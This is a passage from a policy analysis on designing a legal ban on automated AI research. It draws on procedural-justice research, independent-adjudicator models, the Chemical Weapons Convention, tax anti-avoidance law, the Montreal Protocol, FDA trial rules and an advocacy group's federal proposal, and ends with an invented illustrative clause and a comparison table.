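### Do people obey decisions they find fair?

A lawful ban would still depend on cooperation. Officials cannot watch every experiment, so they need engineers who report violations and companies that keep honest records. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people cooperate more when they think officials have treated them fairly, meaning that the officials listen, apply the rules neutrally, show respect and explain their decisions.

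Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who had found the police and courts fair were more likely to see their authority as legitimate, and people who saw it as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. People's own sense of right and wrong predicted obedience better than either legitimacy or the expected risk of punishment.

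Surveys like this cannot establish cause and effect, since law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. A 2017 review by Nagin and Telep found many correlations but little proof that fairer treatment makes people more law-abiding. Experiments give mixed results. In Queensland, police used a courteous script at 30 roadside breath-testing operations and their normal, brief routine at 30 others. Drivers who heard the script were somewhat more satisfied (0.18 standard deviations) and reported very slightly more compliance (0.07). A difference of 0.07 means that about 53% of them would score above the average driver in the other group, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. Only about one driver in eight returned the survey. When Scottish police tried a similar approach, drivers became less satisfied.

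A later trial in three American cities found a larger effect. Researchers gave some officers 40 hours of training in fair procedure, and the crime hot spots these officers patrolled had 14% fewer incidents than the comparison areas. But residents did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate, so Tyler's explanation may not be right.

Nobody has run such a test on companies that would have to give up their most valuable research. A courteous hearing is unlikely to persuade a board to forgo billions of dollars. Fair procedure might matter more to employees, over a thousand of whom signed the July letter asking for a way to pace AI. They are the people most likely to notice a violation, and they would have less reason to report it if they saw a regulator punish one laboratory and excuse another for the same work. Critics of Tyler's approach warn that pleasant procedures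 can make people accept bad decisions, so a regulator should not treat satisfied companies as evidence that it is doing its job.

### Finding independent adjudicators

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, jurors with no background in AI would decide criminal cases after hearing rival experts argue over whether research had accelerated greatly. An agency could not always avoid a jury trial by imposing fines itself. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had to give a man accused of fraud a jury trial before fining him, and companies would cite that decision against an AI regulator.

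The new department would decide on charters and regulations. Reason points out that it would be a Cabinet department, so the President could remove its head at will, and the meaning of "greatly" could change after an election. The bill's expert board would give independent advice, but the department would not have to follow it.

Independent experts for the board would also be hard to find. Most people who understand frontier research work, used to work or hope to work at the companies that do it, and many own shares in them. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied whether financial ties were linked to votes on the US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company that made the drug voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members overall. She found no such bias among members with ties to several competing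 companies.

A regulator who relied on that last finding to appoint people with links to many AI companies would be taking a risk. These people might well be neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, but a lenient reading of the ban would benefit every company whose shares they owned. It would be safer to make experts sell their shares and wait before returning to the industry, and to pay them enough to accept those terms.

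An antitrust case offers a model for handling both independence and secrecy. When Microsoft settled with the American government in the early 2000s, the court set up a technical committee of three software experts. The government and Microsoft each chose one member, and those two chose the third. None of them could have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year. They had offices at the company, could read its source code and had to keep it confidential. The committee helped to resolve complaints for years, but the settlement barred anyone from using its findings as evidence in court, which a research ban would need to allow.

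Precedent would do little to clarify a vague ban if the evidence were kept secret. If a court ruled that a laboratory had broken the law but blacked out what its agents had done, as Anthropic blacked out much of METR's evidence, other laboratories couldn't use the ruling to work out what was legal. This differs from the problem in terrorism trials, where the accused may not see the case against them, because a laboratory already knows its own secrets.

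Congress could prevent some of this by deciding in advance what companies must disclose. In a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not for revealing data that Monsanto submitted when the law already warned that officials might disclose it. A licence for AI research could carry the same warning and list the facts that any ruling would make public, such as how many experiments the agents ran, who checked them and how much faster training became.

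## Can a ban combine fixed lines with case-by-case judgment?

A ban can fix some lines in advance, such as a list of forbidden methods, and leave an official or a court to judge the remaining cases under a phrase like "greatly accelerate". The Chemical Weapons Convention, tax law, the treaty that protects the ozone layer and the rules for drug trials all combine the two approaches in different ways, and each has a decades-long track record.

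### A list backed by a purpose test

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Even then, the type and quantity must fit the purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

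The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The ban itself also covers chemicals that aren't on the lists. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is on the third list because factories need large amounts of it to make plastics. A state that loaded phosgene into shells would break the treaty, and so would a state that loaded shells with chlorine, which is on none of the lists.

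The treaty has a good record with declared weapons. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and had destroyed them all by July 2023, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The purpose test has also worked against a government that used an unlisted chemical, chlorine. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the organisation's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

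The lists change slowly. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that were not on any schedule. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals that October. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that members agreed in November 2019, and OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the change took effect, 27 months after the attack. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

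Kelle (2022) describes the bargaining in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. The three countries defined their families so broadly that the families covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some variants. Russia objected that many of these might not be very toxic, and its own version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russia also proposed three other groups, one of which failed the treaty's criteria for listing. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its opposition once the other members had accepted additions it had proposed.

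About ten weeks after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The lists covered 300 billion molecules, but the OPCW (2020) reported that the poison resembled the newly listed chemicals without being one of them. The poison was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, so nobody had to amend anything to call the attack illegal. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

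Getting an answer was harder. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which replied within days with a long set of documents that didn't address them. Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments said laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a poison from South American frogs, in samples from his body (Lawless, *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*). Russia denied responsibility and argued that frog toxins belong under the separate treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors (Meduza, *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations*, 2026).

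The argument about toxins is weak because the convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and a toxin can fall under both treaties (Lieber Institute, *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, 2026). But few toxins are on the schedules, so inspectors don't routinely look for them. In March 2026 the five governments requested clarification through the OPCW's Executive Council. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany alleged that Russia had a second undeclared weapons programme. Russia replied eight days after the request, but France was still pursuing the matter in May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

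A research ban could copy this structure, with a list of methods that laboratories must declare and a broader ban on any automated work intended to produce more capable AI. MIRI's draft treaty has only a list, though officials can revise it under *Article VIII*. A test based on purpose would be harder to apply to AI than to poison. Very few people have an innocent reason to put nerve agent in someone's clothes, whereas AI companies work every day to make AI more capable. Officials would have to separate automated work from human work with the same purpose.

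### Precise rules backed by an anti-avoidance clause

Tax officials usually know the purpose of a scheme, because its only effect is to reduce tax. American judges have refused to honour some such schemes since the 1930s, and Congress wrote their test into the tax code in 2010 as the economic substance doctrine. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. Before 2010, some courts accepted transactions that met only one of these conditions.

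Suppose a company pays a bank $1 million to arrange a circle of trades that leaves the company where it started but creates a paper loss of $100 million. At a tax rate of 21%, the loss would cut its tax bill by $21 million. The trades fail both conditions, so the company owes the $21 million plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if it didn't disclose the trades. It can't escape the penalty by showing that a lawyer approved the scheme.

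Ignoring interest, the scheme would be worth trying without a penalty unless the chance of being caught was above 95%. The 40% penalty lowers that threshold to 68%. Tax authorities audit few transactions closely enough to reach either threshold, so the clause mainly deters people who expect scrutiny. A handful of AI companies with resident inspectors would expect it.

The effect of the 2010 law is hard to judge because prosecutions and disclosure rules had already ended much of the trade in tax shelters. The American tax shelter boom came around 2000. In 2004 Congress introduced stiff penalties for hiding such schemes. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling shelters that had created at least $11 billion in false losses, and it paid $456 million.

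Another kind of tax shelter grew after 2010. Investors bought shares in land, gave up the right to build on it, and claimed charitable deductions several times larger than they had paid. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fought these deductions largely by disputing valuations and paperwork. In 2022 Congress disallowed deductions above two and a half times the investment for most new deals. A fixed line worked better than a general test once officials understood the scheme.

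The IRS was also cautious with its new power. From 2011 to 2022, its examiners needed a senior official's approval to impose the penalty. Courts still disagree about basic questions, such as whether they must first decide, as a separate step, if the doctrine is relevant to a transaction. A federal court in Colorado saw no need for that step in 2023, but the Tax Court held in 2025 that it is required.

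Other countries have general anti-avoidance rules that cover the whole tax code. Australia adopted its current rule in 1981 and Canada adopted one in 1988. Both governments lost important cases and later strengthened their rules, Australia in 2013 and Canada in 2024. Britain's 2013 rule is deliberately hard to invoke. It applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must get an independent panel's opinion before using the rule.

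In a research ban, an anti-avoidance clause would work well against laboratories that split up their training runs. If a laboratory divided a run of 4 × 10²² operations into five pieces to stay inside MIRI's safe harbour, an official could ask whether the division had meaningfully changed the research. That question is much easier to answer than whether the research "greatly accelerated" progress. But the clause would not have stopped Nvidia's H20, which was a real product with real customers and was slower at training than the banned chips. Anti-avoidance law catches pretences, but companies can also get around a line by changing what they actually do.

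### Lines that officials can move quickly

When a company really changes its product, the only remedy may be to move the line. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has an unusual procedure for this. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on any chemical already covered, as long as that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification. In practice, members have always tried to reach consensus.

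Members used the procedure almost at once. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, members decided to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries up to 1996. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, so members don't have to wait for a crisis to reconsider a limit.

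Adding a new chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments proposed controlling these in 2009 and agreed to do so in 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019.

Under the Montreal Protocol, an Implementation Committee of ten countries handles violations. Every party to the treaty reports its production and trade each year, and the committee examines those that miss a target. It usually starts by asking for a plan to comply and offering help. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the CFC deadline. Other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. The treaty's 198 parties have together cut ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 98% from their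 peak, according to the UN Environment Programme.

These figures rely on governments' own reports, which have omitted at least one large violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, though reported production was close to zero. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the discovery. AI research emits no gas that outsiders could measure, so a similar violation could last much longer.

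Manufacturers had also found substitutes they could sell at a profit, but laboratories have no equally profitable substitute for automated research. Even the fast procedure takes about a year, because members need six months' notice of a proposal and a decision normally takes effect six months later. If METR's trend held, the length of task AI can complete would grow tenfold in that time.

American law might cause further delay. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for a pesticide, because it considered the decision a political commitment. A laboratory would cite the case if an international body lowered a computing limit that Congress had approved, even though the case didn't concern the tightening procedure.

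### Answers before the work begins

A regulator can avoid some of these delays by deciding on each project before it starts. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its laboratory results and its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Two FDA doctors, Lapteva and Pariser, studied about 1,400 applications and found that the agency had stopped roughly 9% of them.

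The deadline works because the agency knows what to look for, and because silence counts as permission. A regulator without enough staff can still fall behind. Britain's medicines agency didn't clear its backlog of overdue trial applications until September 2023. Permission also doesn't guarantee safety. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill within hours of taking a drug called TGN1412 in a trial the same agency had authorised.

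Tax rulings are slower. A company can pay the IRS to say in writing how the law applies to a planned transaction, and the answer typically takes months. In 2022 the IRS introduced a faster service for some corporate questions, which aims to answer within 12 weeks. Multinationals can agree with the IRS in advance on how to price sales between their subsidiaries, but the typical agreement completed in 2023 took about three and a half years. These agreements are probably a closer comparison to AI research than drug trials are, since each depends on confidential facts about one complicated company.

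Governments can also use private rulings to attract companies with lenient treatment. In 2014 journalists published hundreds of rulings in which Luxembourg had approved arrangements that let multinationals pay very little tax. For years one official had headed the office that approved them. The IRS publishes its rulings with names and trade secrets removed, so rivals can see what it has allowed, though they can't rely on another company's ruling as precedent.

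### Government examiners and a rising floor

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a plan for federal law that combines several of these methods. The plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

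Each company would write its own safety framework, as the leading ones do now, but the framework would have to meet binding federal standards. Automated AI research would be one of five risks that every framework had to address. The company would have to state in advance which test results would make it act, and the regulator could find those thresholds inadequate. Later standards could not protect the public less than earlier ones, so a company could no longer weaken its own thresholds at will.

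Government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks, would check both the framework and the company's compliance with it. Private firms might take over some of this work later, but only the government could judge whether a framework was good enough. In an emergency, a senior official could halt a company's work at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

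Companies would also report how far they had automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people examine. Regulators would judge these figures against a broader test of "meaningful" oversight, which requires, among other things, that a supervisor can properly assess each automated action as fast as the actions arrive. In the overnight tuning of case B, a person who reviewed all thousand experiments in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each.

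ARI's plan would mainly give the government the evidence and staff it would need for a ban on automated research. ARI does not propose such a ban, and its plan has no licences or advance rulings. A company that passed every examination would still get no safe harbour from lawsuits. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a very long time in AI, but the standards could change during that period.

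### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an invented example of how the methods could be combined, and its numbers are placeholders. "Developer" means a company above ARI's two thresholds.

1. Safe harbour: A developer may use AI in research on AI if the AI stops within one hour of a person's last instruction and starts no training run. It may also let AI vary numerical settings within ranges that a person fixed beforehand.
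2. Prohibited core: No developer may add to the code that trains its general-purpose models a new training method that AI agents both devised and tested. A person's approval of the finished method is no defence.
3. Presumption: The regulator shall presume that any other use of AI agents to develop, test or improve the efficiency of general-purpose models is unlawful. The developer may rebut this by showing that the work is reasonably designed for a purpose other than making models more capable, and that neither the results nor any computing power they free will go into developing more capable models.
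4. Anti-avoidance: The regulator may disregard a step, or treat separate projects or companies as one, if the arrangement has no substantial purpose except to escape this clause.
5. Rulings: The regulator shall answer a request for a ruling within 30 days and publish the answer without trade secrets. Work under paragraph 3 may not begin without a favourable ruling. If the regulator misses the deadline, a court may order it to answer within seven days.
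6. Revision: The regulator shall review the one-hour limit every six months and may change it by regulation. Only Congress may change paragraph 2. The clause expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

Prison sentences would apply only to people who knowingly broke paragraph 2 or disobeyed a written order, to limit the problem of fair notice. Other violations would lead to fines or the loss of a licence. Unlike in drug trials, silence from the regulator would not count as permission, because some mistakes here could be irreversible.

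The table compares this clause with a pure rule ("No AI agent may start a training run unless a person has approved it") and a pure standard ("No developer may use AI in a way that greatly accelerates AI research").

| Case | Pure rule | Pure standard | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed by the safe harbour |
| B, overnight tuning | Banned, unless a person approves the whole batch | Probably allowed once; unclear if it happens every night | Allowed if a person fixed the ranges; otherwise banned |
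| C, new algorithm | Banned, unless a person approves the list of tests | Depends on the size of the gain and how a court measures it | Banned |
| D, safety research | Banned, unless a person approves the runs | Depends on the speed-up, whatever the purpose | Allowed with a ruling, if the speed-up stays unused |
| E, cheaper product | Allowed, unless it needs a training run | Depends on whether freed computing power counts | Allowed with a ruling, if the freed power stays out of research |

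The pure rule is easy to apply but almost as easy to evade, because a person could approve a thousand runs with one click. The pure standard clearly settles only the case of the accepted code. Under the illustrative clause, an engineer could classify the first three cases from the laboratory's logs, if the laboratory has not falsified them.

Even there, someone would test the boundary between a setting and a method. A laboratory could have agents write 500 training algorithms, number them, and let other agents "vary a numerical setting" from 1 to 500. The anti-avoidance paragraph easily covers that. It would be less useful against a researcher who spent a week rewriting the agents' algorithm and made real changes, because a person would have done some of the devising.

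The safety research in case D remains hard to regulate. If the agents discover that a certain kind of data makes models both more honest and faster to train, the researchers can't forget it. A year later, the regulator would have to decide whether a faster training run had used the discovery. The prohibited core would also block a useful safety method that agents had devised and tested if it worked by changing how models are trained. Congress could add an exception for such methods, but laboratories would then describe their algorithms as safety methods.

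Case E is hard because a laboratory could obey the ruling, use all the freed chips to serve more customers, and spend the extra revenue on new chips for research. To prevent that, the regulator would have to control the laboratory's whole research budget. A cap on total computing power for research would then be simpler, though it would restrict human researchers too.

### Whether a mixed design has the faults of both

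A sceptic could object that companies will game the fixed parts of such a clause while officials abuse the vague ones. The Volcker rule also mixed fixed and vague parts, and regulators later reversed its 60-day presumption. Braithwaite's warning about conflicts between tax rules also applies to a clause with six paragraphs.

But the parts can also correct each other's errors. In the earlier example based on Craswell and Calfee's work, a narrower range of possible limits made the laboratory stop at 40 projects instead of running all 75. A safe harbour and a prohibited core narrow the range this way. An advance ruling can then let the laboratory run the ten worthwhile projects it dropped out of caution, which neither the rule nor the standard could do alone.

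A mixed law costs more than a rule. With the invented costs used earlier for Kaplow's analysis, 900 cases cost 300 units under a rule redrafted yearly and 1,804 under a standard. If a mixed law had the drafting costs of both and its fixed parts settled 90% of cases, leaving 10% for full judgment, it would cost 466 units, about 55% more than the rule. If the fixed parts settled only half the cases, the total would be 1,114.

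That share depends largely on the regulator's restraint. If the regulator used the anti-avoidance paragraph against ordinary coding, engineers could no longer trust the one-hour safe harbour, and the law would work as a standard but with more paperwork. Britain's high bar and independent panel are sensible safeguards against this. If the regulator never used the paragraph, companies could design around the rule. The IRS came fairly close to this in the first years of its own anti-avoidance rule.
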